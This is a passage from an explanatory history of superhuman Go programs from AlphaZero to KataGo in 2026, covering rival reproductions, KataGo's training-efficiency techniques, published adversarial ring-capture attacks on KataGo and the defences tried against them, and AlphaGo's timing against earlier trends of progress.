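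AlphaZero also had no 55% test. It always played its training games with the latest network, whether or not that network had beaten the previous one. Training still worked, so the test had not been essential to keeping the loop stable. The number of simulations per move in training fell from 1,600 to 800.

In Go, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee's rating after eight hours of training and finished after 34, with 5,000 TPUs generating its training games. It then played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Both programs used the same hardware and had one minute a move. AlphaZero won 60 games, 31 of 50 as White and 29 of 50 as Black. If the programs were equally strong, AlphaZero would score at least that well about 3% of the time. If the score reflects their true strength, AlphaZero was about 70 Elo points ahead.

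However, AlphaZero had more training. It played 21 million games to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, and its training batches were twice as large. If the games were equally long, it did about twice as much searching during training, even though it ran fewer simulations per move. The match therefore shows that the method could work without using Go's symmetries, but not that AlphaZero learned more efficiently.

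The final paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, gives different figures for Go. AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee and trained for 13 days. It passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many training steps as in the first paper, but each step took about nine times as long. DeepMind had probably retrained it and had it play more games per step.

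In both papers, AlphaZero played the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind published no match between AlphaZero and the version trained for 40 days, and wrote in the first paper that it had not tried to reproduce that training run.

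## Other teams reach superhuman play, 2016–2019

DeepMind published its methods but not AlphaGo's code or trained networks, so other teams had to build their own programs from the papers. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap in March 2016, the best of the other programs still needed about three stones against a professional. Eight days after that match, Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi 9p by 4.5 points with three stones, and Facebook's darkforest lost to him with the same handicap. Both were exhibition games after the UEC Cup, a yearly computer Go tournament in Tokyo, according to the Dutch research institute CWI. A year later, the tournament's winner played a professional with no handicap.

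### Programs built on the first AlphaGo paper

On 1 March 2016 the Japanese internet company Dwango launched DeepZenGo, a project to bring Zen to world-class strength. The engineering site fabcross for エンジニア reported that Dwango built the team around Zen's developers, Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato. The University of Tokyo's Matsuo Lab also helped. In August Zen lost to Zhou Junxun 9p with a two-stone handicap, but in September it reached 9 dan on KGS, two ranks higher than in January.

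In November 2016 DeepZenGo lost 2–1 in three even games against Cho Chikun, whom many considered the world's best player in the 1980s. The time limits were the same as in Lee Sedol's match, and the program ran on 44 processor cores and four GPUs, according to computer-go.info. In American Go E-Journal's *Cho defeats Deep Zen Go; Game 2 Tonight at 11* (2016), Michael Redmond judged that in the first game the program had played the opening and middle game at professional level and lost in the endgame.

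On the forum thread *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)*, pookpooi judged DeepZenGo equal to the October 2015 AlphaGo running on a single machine. A friend of pookpooi's thought that only the cluster version could have taken a game from Cho, who was much stronger than Fan Hui. By either estimate, DeepZenGo was about 13 months behind DeepMind. CWI's *World Go Championship 2017* records that in March DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan and beat Iyama Yuta. Its two wins in six even games suggest professional but not superhuman strength.

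Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had no Go program when DeepMind announced AlphaGo. The next day one of its vice-presidents, Yao Xing, asked the engineer Liu Yongsheng whether he was confident he could build one. Liu described the resulting program, Fine Art, in an interview with Synced (2017). The results from August 2016 on come from games on Fox Go, Tencent's own server.

| Date | Fine Art's strength |
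|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demonstration, about 5 kyu |
| End of June 2016 | Above amateur 6 dan |
| 23 August 2016 | First win over a professional |
| 19 November 2016 | One win and one loss against Ke Jie |
| 28 November 2016 | Five wins and one loss against Park Junghwan |
| From 14 February 2017 | About 90% wins against national and world champions |

Fine Art gained about ten amateur ranks in its first four months. Liu said its design more or less followed AlphaGo's 2016 paper. It learned from human games and then from self-play, and the team added its own ways of generating better training games. He thought it was much better at capturing races than many other programs. His team had 13 people, some of whom knew nothing about Go, and professional players looked for faults in the program's games. He also said Fine Art used less hardware than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo, and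 that a single-machine version was nearly as strong as the distributed one.

In March 2017 Fine Art won all eleven of its games at the UEC Cup (TechNode, 2017) and beat DeepZenGo in the final. It then beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap. DeepMind had declined an invitation to the tournament.

A 90% win rate against champions corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. That is strong evidence of superhuman play in online games, 11 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It doesn't match AlphaGo Master's record of 60 straight wins, which a program with a 90% win rate would achieve only about once in 550 attempts.

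After an upgrade on 10 January 2018, Fine Art gave professionals a two-stone handicap in 34 games and won 30, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. On 17 January it gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves. Ke said that Fine Art was as strong as he was even after giving two stones.

The size of that handicap is uncertain. When Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two stones in a November 2018 exhibition, a contributor to *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) pointed out that Black had given 7.5 points of komi, so the handicap amounted to one free move. If the January games had the same terms, and a stone is worth Labelle's 302 Elo points at this level, Fine Art's 30–4 record implies a lead of about 650 points over its opponents. Without komi, the lead would be about 800. Both figures exceed the 500-point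 lead that Master's 60 straight wins support, so Fine Art had probably reached a comparable level about a year after Master.

Other Chinese companies were not far behind Tencent. In May 2018 Golaxy won 40 of 41 games against top players, playing White without komi.

### Leela Zero and its volunteers

On 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released an open-source copy called Leela Zero. His earlier Go program, Leela, had come third on the full board at the 2008 Computer Olympiad. Leela Zero used almost the same training method and network design as AlphaGo Zero. The only notable change to the network was an extra input plane, which gave Black and White separate planes to mark whose turn it was.

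Pascutto did not have DeepMind's computers, so volunteers supplied the self-play games. Each volunteer ran a program that used the current network to play games and sent them to a central server. The project trained new networks on these games. Usually more than 500 computers took part. Self-play suits this arrangement because each game is independent, so the machines seldom need to communicate.

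The first network, in November 2017, had a single layer with eight filters. By late April 2018 the project was using networks with 15 residual blocks and 192 filters. The last network, released when the training server closed in February 2021, had 40 blocks, like the larger version of AlphaGo Zero.

Leela Zero came third in an international tournament in Fuzhou, China, on 28 April 2018. PhoenixGo beat Fine Art 2–1 in the final. Both programs were from Tencent. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists PhoenixGo among the copies of AlphaGo Zero with a publicly available network.

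Leela Zero never played a formal match against the best professionals, so it is hard to say when it surpassed them. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2018) mentions wins over 9-dan professionals by 2 May 2018, but gives no scores or conditions. A better clue is Facebook's test of its prototype program against the April 2018 version of Leela Zero, with 50 seconds a move for each side. The prototype won 980 games and lost 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points.

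The same prototype won all 20 of its games against top professionals. If its lead over them was also about 700 points, Leela Zero was roughly their equal. But a program only 320 points ahead would win 20 games in a row about 5% of the time, so Leela Zero could have been much weaker than the professionals. In February 2019 *ELF OpenGo*, the paper on Facebook's program, described Leela Zero as superhuman. Leela Zero therefore probably passed the professionals between spring 2018 and early 2019.

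The developers of Leela Zero and Facebook's program had made their networks interchangeable, and Leela Zero at times trained on data from Facebook's stronger networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, notes that this probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have alone.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook began to reproduce AlphaGo Zero in early 2018. The team included Yuandong Tian, who had built darkforest, and it reused darkforest's code for the rules of Go. On 2 May, Tian and Zitnick announced the release of the program and its trained network in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (2018). They first reported a 200–0 record against Leela Zero, then found that their setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. A rerun with equal time ended 198–2, and a larger test of nearly 1,000 games confirmed that ELF OpenGo was stronger.

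In April, the program played five games each against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, Kim Jiseok, Shin Jinseo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, and won all 20. It ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and did not search during its opponents' turns. The players had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and one lasted more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a substantial bonus for a win.

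These 20 straight wins are better evidence of superhuman strength than any of DeepMind's matches. The professionals had a reason to try hard and could take as much time as they wanted. An equally strong program would win 20 games in a row only about once in a million attempts. In some games the program's estimate of its chances of winning suddenly fell, partly because it misread ladders, but no player kept the advantage.

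The program that won these games was a prototype. Facebook had changed its code during training, so nobody could reproduce it exactly. The team then trained a new network from scratch, using 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight more to train on them. The run took 16 days and produced about 20 million games. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) says the program beat professionals after this training, but the new network never played them. Facebook judged the new network superhuman after nine days of training because it had become as strong as the prototype. The finished version was about 150 Elo points stronger.

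### Unstable training and slow learning of ladders

Facebook also used the program to study how the method learns. The team regularly saved the network during training and tested each version against fixed opponents. The network grew stronger over the whole run, but its strength varied widely from one version to the next, even against weak opponents. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, did not reduce this variation.

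An ordinary Elo curve can hide such setbacks. If each network is rated only on games against its predecessor, the rating rises whenever the newer network wins, even if it has become worse against other opponents. When the team compared all the saved networks with one another, it found that the program had weakened between 300,000 and 400,000 training batches.

DeepMind had reported smooth progress for AlphaGo Zero. ELF OpenGo's progress may have differed because it, like AlphaZero, left out the 55% test for new networks. Facebook had started with the test but found it slow. On its hardware, dropping the test and letting games continue while the network changed produced more than five times as many games. After 12 hours of training with small networks, the version without the test beat the version with it 100–0.

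The team ran into two other sources of instability:

- Early in training the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. The program corrected this by training on equal numbers of wins for Black and White.
- Training suffered when the program produced far fewer than ten new games per training batch, probably because the network memorised the games it had. DeepMind had nevertheless trained AlphaGo Zero with about seven.

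To study ladders, Facebook collected 100 games in which a ladder had been decisive and tested the network on them throughout training. The network's error rate generally fell while the learning rate stayed the same, rose each time the learning rate was reduced, and then fell again. The network still made mistakes late in training. Searching 6,400 positions instead of 1,600 usually helped but did not eliminate them.

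The team suspects that a convolutional network's structure is poorly suited to ladders, so the network memorises particular ladders instead of learning a rule from a few examples, as a human beginner does.

The team accidentally gave errors in the move probabilities only 1/362 of their normal weight, so the network learned mainly to predict the winner. The program still reached about amateur dan level, but then improved extremely slowly. A Go program that searches with good position estimates but poor move suggestions therefore seems unable to get much stronger than that.

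### How far behind DeepMind they were

The table matches each program with the AlphaGo version whose results or method it first approached.

| | DeepZenGo | Fine Art | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Zen's developers, Dwango and a university lab | 13 people at Tencent | Pascutto and volunteers | Seven authors at Facebook |
| Hardware during play | 44 CPU cores, 4 GPUs | Less than AlphaGo's, according to Liu | 4 GPUs in Fuzhou, according to a Slashdot reader | 1 GPU |
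| Hardware for training | Not given | Tencent's cloud | Usually over 500 volunteers' computers | 2,008 GPUs for the final version |
| Published help | First AlphaGo paper | First AlphaGo paper | AlphaGo Zero paper, later Facebook's data | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers |
| Evidence of strength | 1–2 against Cho, November 2016 | About 90% against champions online, February 2017 | Indirect, between April 2018 and February 2019 | 20–0 against top-30 professionals, April 2018 |
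| Matching version | AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 |
| Lag | 13 months | 11 months | 6 to 16 months | 6 months |

The lags behind AlphaGo Zero are counted from its publication, but DeepMind had finished training it before then, so they understate how far behind the other teams were. ELF OpenGo's results against people are most comparable to AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie in May 2017, which makes the lag 11 months. Nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaGo Zero, so it is unknown whether ELF OpenGo was as strong.

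Fine Art was probably the strongest program after DeepMind retired AlphaGo. IPSJ Magazine (2019) reported that it won more than 90% of its games against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and that only China's top players could use it. Professionals in Japan and South Korea relied on the free programs. Facebook (2019) quoted a Korea Baduk Association official as saying that almost every competitive Korean professional used ELF OpenGo to analyse games.

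### What a quick copy shows

Zen and darkforest are the best evidence of what other teams could do without DeepMind's papers, because both programs predate the first one. Their developers had begun to use neural networks to choose moves, but in March 2016 the programs still played professionals with three-stone handicaps. Only eight months later, Zen won an even game against Cho. AlphaGo's published design probably explains much of that improvement, but Dwango's support began at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

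Fine Art, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo each started after the paper it followed was published. Their success is good evidence that the published descriptions were nearly complete, and that the method did not depend on DeepMind's staff, code or chips. DeepMind had left out some details, such as the constant that controls how much AlphaGo Zero's search explores, for which Facebook tried several values and settled on 1.5.

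How quickly a team can copy a method is weak evidence of how hard it was to discover. The teams that copied DeepMind's method knew that the goal was achievable and which design had worked. They could skip the alternatives that DeepMind had tried and abandoned, including its first, unstable attempts to learn entirely from self-play.

Independent invention is a better test of how obvious each step was, and by that test the value network was the least obvious. Thomas Anthony independently developed nearly the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero's, and several groups built strong move predictors, but no other team is known to have had a dan-level value network before January 2016.

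But other programmers may also have lacked the computing power to try it. The developers of the Japanese program MaruZero made little progress on a home computer with two graphics cards, even though they had DeepMind's papers to follow. To save computation, they replaced the tree search with a network that predicts territory. After about six months of self-play, MaruZero won more than 90% of its games against GNU Go, a 5-kyu program. Its developers estimated that it had used as much computation by then as AlphaGo Zero's training used in 42 minutes.

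## KataGo: cheaper training, greater strength and a lasting weakness, 2019–2026

In 2019 David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, used fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days to train KataGo, a program slightly stronger than Facebook's ELF OpenGo. KataGo uses AlphaGo Zero's training loop, and Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* how he made the program learn more from each game.

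### How KataGo learns faster

The training loop produces one result per game and search probabilities for every move. The results teach the network to judge positions, which works best with many quick games, even if the play is a little weaker. The search probabilities teach it to choose moves, and long searches are better for this because a short search rarely departs from the network's own move probabilities. AlphaZero had compromised by running 800 simulations for every move.

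KataGo instead runs a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a fast search on the rest, and trains only on the positions with full searches. For most of the run, the limits were 1,000 and 200 simulations. In a 200-move game, full searches on every turn would take up to 200,000 simulations, while the mixture takes 50 × 1,000 + 150 × 200 = 80,000. The same computation therefore produces 2.5 game results instead of one, but only 125 full searches to learn from instead of 200.

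Wu also changed how the program explores. AlphaGo Zero's noise makes the search try some unlikely moves, but a good move can look bad after its first simulation, and the search then abandons it. Once a move from the current position has received one simulation, KataGo gives it at least

n_forced = √(2 · P · ΣN)

simulations, where P is its probability after the noise and ΣN is the total number of simulations so far. With a P of 5% and 1,000 simulations, the minimum is √100, or 10. Most of these moves really are bad, and a network trained on the raw counts would learn to suggest them. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced simulations from the training target, except those that the normal selection rule would have chosen anyway because the move turned out well.

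A third change, global pooling, helps the network use information from the whole board. An ordinary convolutional layer combines only nearby points, but the right move in a ko fight can depend on threats in the opposite corner. At a few places in the network, KataGo calculates the average and maximum of some planes over the whole board and feeds a weighted mixture of these numbers back to every point.

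During training, the network also learns to predict the opponent's reply, an idea that Wu took from Facebook's darkforest, as well as the final score and which player will own each point at the end. Suppose Black loses because the network wrongly evaluated a corner group as safe. The result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, but the final ownership of each point places the error in that corner.

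Finally, Wu gave KataGo some of the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had done without. The network's input marks liberties, ladders and areas that stay safe even if their owner keeps passing.

To measure each technique's effect, Wu ran two-day training runs that each left one technique out. The last column shows how many times as long training took to reach the same rating without it.

| Technique removed | Elo points lost | Increase in training time |
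|---|---|---|
| Mixture of full and fast searches | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration and pruning | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |

The factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four techniques, which could work in other games, account for a factor of 3.6. The two that depend on Go account for 2.6, so human knowledge of the game was still useful. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the gains don't overlap, which he did not test.

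### Checking the fiftyfold saving

Facebook took ELF OpenGo's final network from a point 13 to 14 days into its run, after 2,000 V100s, a type of data-centre GPU, had done about 74 GPU-years of work. Wu used an average of 26 or 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is 53 times less. His figure includes the GPUs that trained and tested the networks, while Facebook's leaves out the eight used for training, which are too few to affect the comparison. Neither figure covers earlier experiments, such as Facebook's prototype or Wu's informal tests.

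GPU time also depends on how well each team's software used its chips, so Wu made a second comparison. He counted how often each program ran its network to produce training games and weighted the count by the network's size. For ELF he had to estimate the count from the average length of its games and its 1,600 simulations a move. The result was again a factor of about 50.

The published totals make this believable. KataGo played 4.2 million games and ELF about 20 million. KataGo averaged 400 simulations a move across its mixture of searches, a quarter of ELF's number. Wu also began with a small network and moved to larger ones in three steps, which by his formula took about 40% less computation than playing every game with the largest. Together these differences reduce the computation by a factor of about 33. At least half of KataGo's games were on smaller boards, where games are shorter,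 which explains some of the remaining reduction.

It is less clear why KataGo learned so much from so few games. The techniques in the table explain a factor of 9, or about 16 with the saving from small networks. Wu suspects that some of the remaining difference came from infrastructure and implementation. Running on few machines may have helped, since it is harder to keep thousands of GPUs supplied with the newest network.

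KataGo won 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF on a single GPU, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points. Wu estimates that KataGo's training took about a tenth of the computation used for Leela Zero. This probably understates the difference, because he compared the programs at equal numbers of simulations, which favoured Leela Zero's larger final network, and did not count the computation used to produce the Facebook games in Leela Zero's training data.

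The comparison with AlphaZero is much less reliable. Wu puts AlphaZero's training at 41 TPU-years, equivalent to three days on 5,000 chips. DeepMind's first paper reports 34 hours of training, or 19 TPU-years, while its final paper reports 13 days, which would be 178 TPU-years on the same number of chips. KataGo also never played AlphaZero.

Wu roughly estimated that KataGo reached strong professional level in under two days and superhuman level within seven and a half, after about half a GPU-year of computation. He based these estimates on its rating relative to ELF and Leela Zero, and did not test it against professionals.

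### KataGo in 2026

Volunteers have been training KataGo since November 2020. According to the project's training site, 1,520 contributors had supplied 106 million training games by autumn 2026, about 25 times as many as in the 19-day run. Five accounts supplied a third of these games.

This later progress took much more computation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that training the strongest network of 2022 had taken more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days (41 GPU-years), about 30 times as much as the 19-day run and more than half as much as ELF OpenGo.

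Better network designs also contributed. In January 2023 the project released an 18-block network about as strong as its 60-block ones but faster to run. In July 2026 it added support for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which its developers found stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. The volunteers' self-play has used transformers since late August, and a transformer now has the highest reliable rating. The developers suspect that training problems are still limiting the transformers' strength. They also warn that KataGo's ratings may be slightly inflated, because its networks play only one another.

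KataGo needs little hardware to play well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the superhuman threshold for KataGo's December 2023 network at 64 simulations a move. ELF OpenGo used about 80,000 a move against professionals in 2018.

The match against Shin Jinseo in July 2026 gives a rough idea of KataGo's lead over people. Shin received a two-stone handicap because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that he won the third by 11.5 points.

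The time limits helped him too. Shin had five hours a game plus 30-second overtime periods. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not search during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. The newspaper valued the handicap at about 17 points. In the second game Shin chose a long corner sequence that used up much of the board, then focused on protecting his lead.

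If a two-stone handicap made the match even, KataGo was about 370 to 450 Elo points stronger than Shin under these conditions. The lower figure is based on a handicap worth 17 points, or 1.2 stones, and the higher one on the usual 1.5 stones. Both use Labelle's value of 302 Elo points per stone. KataGo would then win roughly nine in ten games without a handicap. Three games are too few to show that the match was even, and KataGo would have been stronger with more time.

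### Recent rebuilds

Generating self-play games takes more computing power than any other part of this kind of training. KataGo's games are public, so a team can now train a strong network without generating many of its own. In March 2026 a contributor called hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo, released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

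Eric Jang, whose background is in neural networks for robotics, has also rebuilt an AlphaGo-style program. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he cited KataGo when describing how the computation needed for a strong Go program had changed. He published his code in *AutoGo*, under the name ericjang, mainly to study how far AI can automate an AI researcher's work. His best model wins 77% of its games against the large network that KataGo adopted in April 2026, a lead of about 210 Elo points. That win rate can't be converted into a saving in training computation, because it also depends on how much search each side gets.

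Training a Go program from scratch still takes substantial computation. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program entirely on its own games, using a method similar to KataGo's. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, slightly more computation than Wu's 19-day run. The program needed 32,768 simulations a move to reach the level of top human players. It won two of three games against professionals.

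### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wu knew early that self-play could leave gaps. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, he describes a Go problem that modern programs all failed. He trained KataGo on that one problem for a week, using the same 28 GPUs as before.

Wang and colleagues searched for gaps automatically. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It learned by the same kind of loop, except that it played KataGo instead of itself. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. Training began against older versions of KataGo without search, then moved to newer versions and longer searches.

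The first adversary exploited the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which stones that are certain to die still count unless the opponent captures them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost on points. After only 20 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 99.9% of games this way. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

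The researchers trained another adversary against this corrected version, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

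The table gives this adversary's results. It used 600 simulations a move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations a move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but ten million simulations take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo's network, yet amateurs beat the adversary easily. No single Elo rating could describe its strength, because it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs.

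People can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations a move. Other players used the trick against ELF OpenGo and Fine Art. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. The programs evidently share the weakness, but an attacker has to adjust to each one.

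### Why the rings confuse the network

To locate the error, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The network processed them similarly up to its 25th layer, but a few planes in the 26th reacted very differently. Later training against the trick changed the same planes, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake.

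Wu has suggested that the network learned a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the method fails on larger groups. For example, a network might add up a chain's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a closed ring, the information could return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties twice. This would explain why the network rates the ring as safe, but the comparison of layers does not establish that this happens.

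### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a version using 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of its games against the same version using 4,096 simulations a move.

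Tseng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, and KataGo played the adversary in 18% of its training games. For the other, they built their transformer-based program, in case convolutional networks were the cause of the weakness. New adversaries beat all three defences.

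| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations a move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring with a very small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring, many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |
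| Nine rounds | Long ring, many stones one move from capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring with several small inner groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was the only one that didn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. This brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

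Most of the successful attacks were variations on a trick, involving rings of stones, that had already appeared in KataGo's training. A person who understands the trick can defend about equally well against any of these rings, but the networks apparently learned each shape separately. Against the two defences based on extra training, the new attacks took from less than 5% to 26% of the computation used to train the program they beat.

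The transformer also lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolution is therefore not the only cause, and KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 is no reason to assume that the weakness has gone. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. If two copies of a program both misjudge rings, they will seldom punish each other for it, so their games contain little that would correct the mistake.

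A better defence may still be possible. KataGo learned to beat each fixed adversary quickly, and in the nine-round experiment training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. If finding attacks took much less computation, a program could train against many more of them. Extra search also made some attacks far less effective, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows.

### What "superhuman" still means

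The attacks do not change how KataGo performs against opponents who play normally. Professionals used it for years without anyone reporting this weakness, and the best of them still needed a two-stone handicap and much more time to win a match against it in 2026. Strength in normal play is what matters when comparing one generation of Go programs with the next.

But "superhuman" usually implies reliability, and KataGo was not reliable against Pelrine, who played it without a handicap under the server's normal conditions. It is superhuman against the opponents it usually meets, but an amateur who knew its weakness could beat it most of the time. A program with fixed weights repeats a mistake until someone retrains it, whereas a person who had lost to the same trick twice would probably look out for it in the third game.

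Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had little chance to find such a weakness in AlphaGo, because they played it in only eight official games in total and had no copy to practise against. Nobody outside DeepMind could try the trick on any version of AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero probably had the same weakness involving rings, since ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero followed its method closely and both had it. The evidence is weaker for the versions that beat Lee and Ke, which also used rollouts and hand-designed inputs.

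## How far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend

How early AlphaGo came depends on how fast Go programs had been improving before it. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The survey came out nearly two years before the Fan Hui match, so AlphaGo's results cannot have influenced it.

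### One stone a year

Grace estimated this rate from several records. In the Taiwanese prize contests that ended in 2000, the handicap that programs needed fell by slightly less than one stone a year. From 2009 to 2013, Zen's KGS rank rose by close to one dan a year, and a longer list of KGS programs showed about the same pace. The evidence for earlier decades was mostly informed guesses by people such as the programmer David Fotland, who warned that the data were poor.

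The average conceals long standstills. The table uses handicap results for the 1990s and KGS ranks from 2006 on.

| Period | Change in the best program's rank | Ranks gained a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1997 | 12 kyu to 6 kyu | 1.0 |
| 1997 to 2006 | 6 kyu to 5 or 6 kyu | 0.1 or less |
| 2006 to March 2012 | 5 or 6 kyu to 6 dan | 1.7 |
| March 2012 to October 2015 | None | Less than 0.3 |

From 1991 to March 2012 the average was 0.8 ranks a year.

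Faster computers contributed to this progress. In the experiments Grace collected, doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace concluded that hardware could account for about half of all progress in Go, which may be slightly too high. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts the doubling time of processor power at two years, which would add only 50 points a year, or about a third of a rank for a typical program of the time. Hardware could still have supplied half if programmers also moved to machines with more processors, as many did after 2006.

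### AlphaGo against the trend

In DeepMind's tournament, the AlphaGo cluster of October 2015 was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone, or 5.3 amateur ranks at DeepMind's figure of 230 points per rank. Zen had first reached Crazy Stone's rank, 6 dan, in March 2012, 3.6 years before the Fan Hui match. At one rank a year, gaining 5.3 ranks would take 5.3 years, so AlphaGo reached its level 1.7 years earlier than that rate would predict.

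The win over Lee Sedol was even closer to the trend. The best programs of 2013 were about four stones weaker than a top professional and ranked no higher than Zen had in March 2012. Improving by one stone a year from March 2012, a program would have caught up in March 2016, the month of the match. The exact agreement is luck, because the four-stone gap was a rough estimate.

AlphaGo looks further ahead of the earlier trend if the trend is measured in Elo. Silver and colleagues gave GNU Go a rating of 431 and a rank of 5 kyu, and gave Crazy Stone, ten ranks higher, a rating of 1,929. The difference is about 150 points per rank, rather than 230. This figure is approximate because the KGS ranks may belong to other versions of the programs, but it is close to the value in KGS's own formula for weaker players. Programs that climbed one rank a year through the kyu and lower dan grades were therefore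 gaining about 150 Elo points a year. At that rate, a gain of 1,211 points would take 8.1 years, so AlphaGo came 4.5 years early.

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, was rated 3,256 points above Crazy Stone and 2,041 above AlphaGo Fan. The gap to AlphaGo Fan is almost nine ranks at 230 points per rank. The next table shows how many years ahead of the earlier trend each program came, starting from March 2012 and rounded to whole years. The rank columns convert AlphaGo's gains to ranks at 230 points per rank, and the Elo columns convert the earlier trend to Elo at 150 points per rank.

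| Trend | Ranks a year | Fan, in ranks | Fan, in Elo | Zero, in ranks | Zero, in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to March 2012 | 0.8 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Grace's three decades | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 2006 to March 2012 | 1.7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

AlphaGo Fan was as strong as one would have expected a Go program to be by 2015 if Monte Carlo tree search had permanently sped up progress. But it came several years earlier than one would have expected from the average rate of progress over the two decades since 1991.

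The calculation subtracts the years of standstill after March 2012, which makes AlphaGo look less remarkable. A forecaster who started from 6 dan in September 2015 and expected one rank a year would have found AlphaGo Fan about five years early instead of two. If the forecaster had expected progress to continue at the standstill's rate of less than one rank in 3.6 years, AlphaGo Fan would have been at least 19 years early. But so short a period, measured in whole ranks, is a poor basis for a trend, especially after the rapid progress just before it.

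### Christiano's estimate

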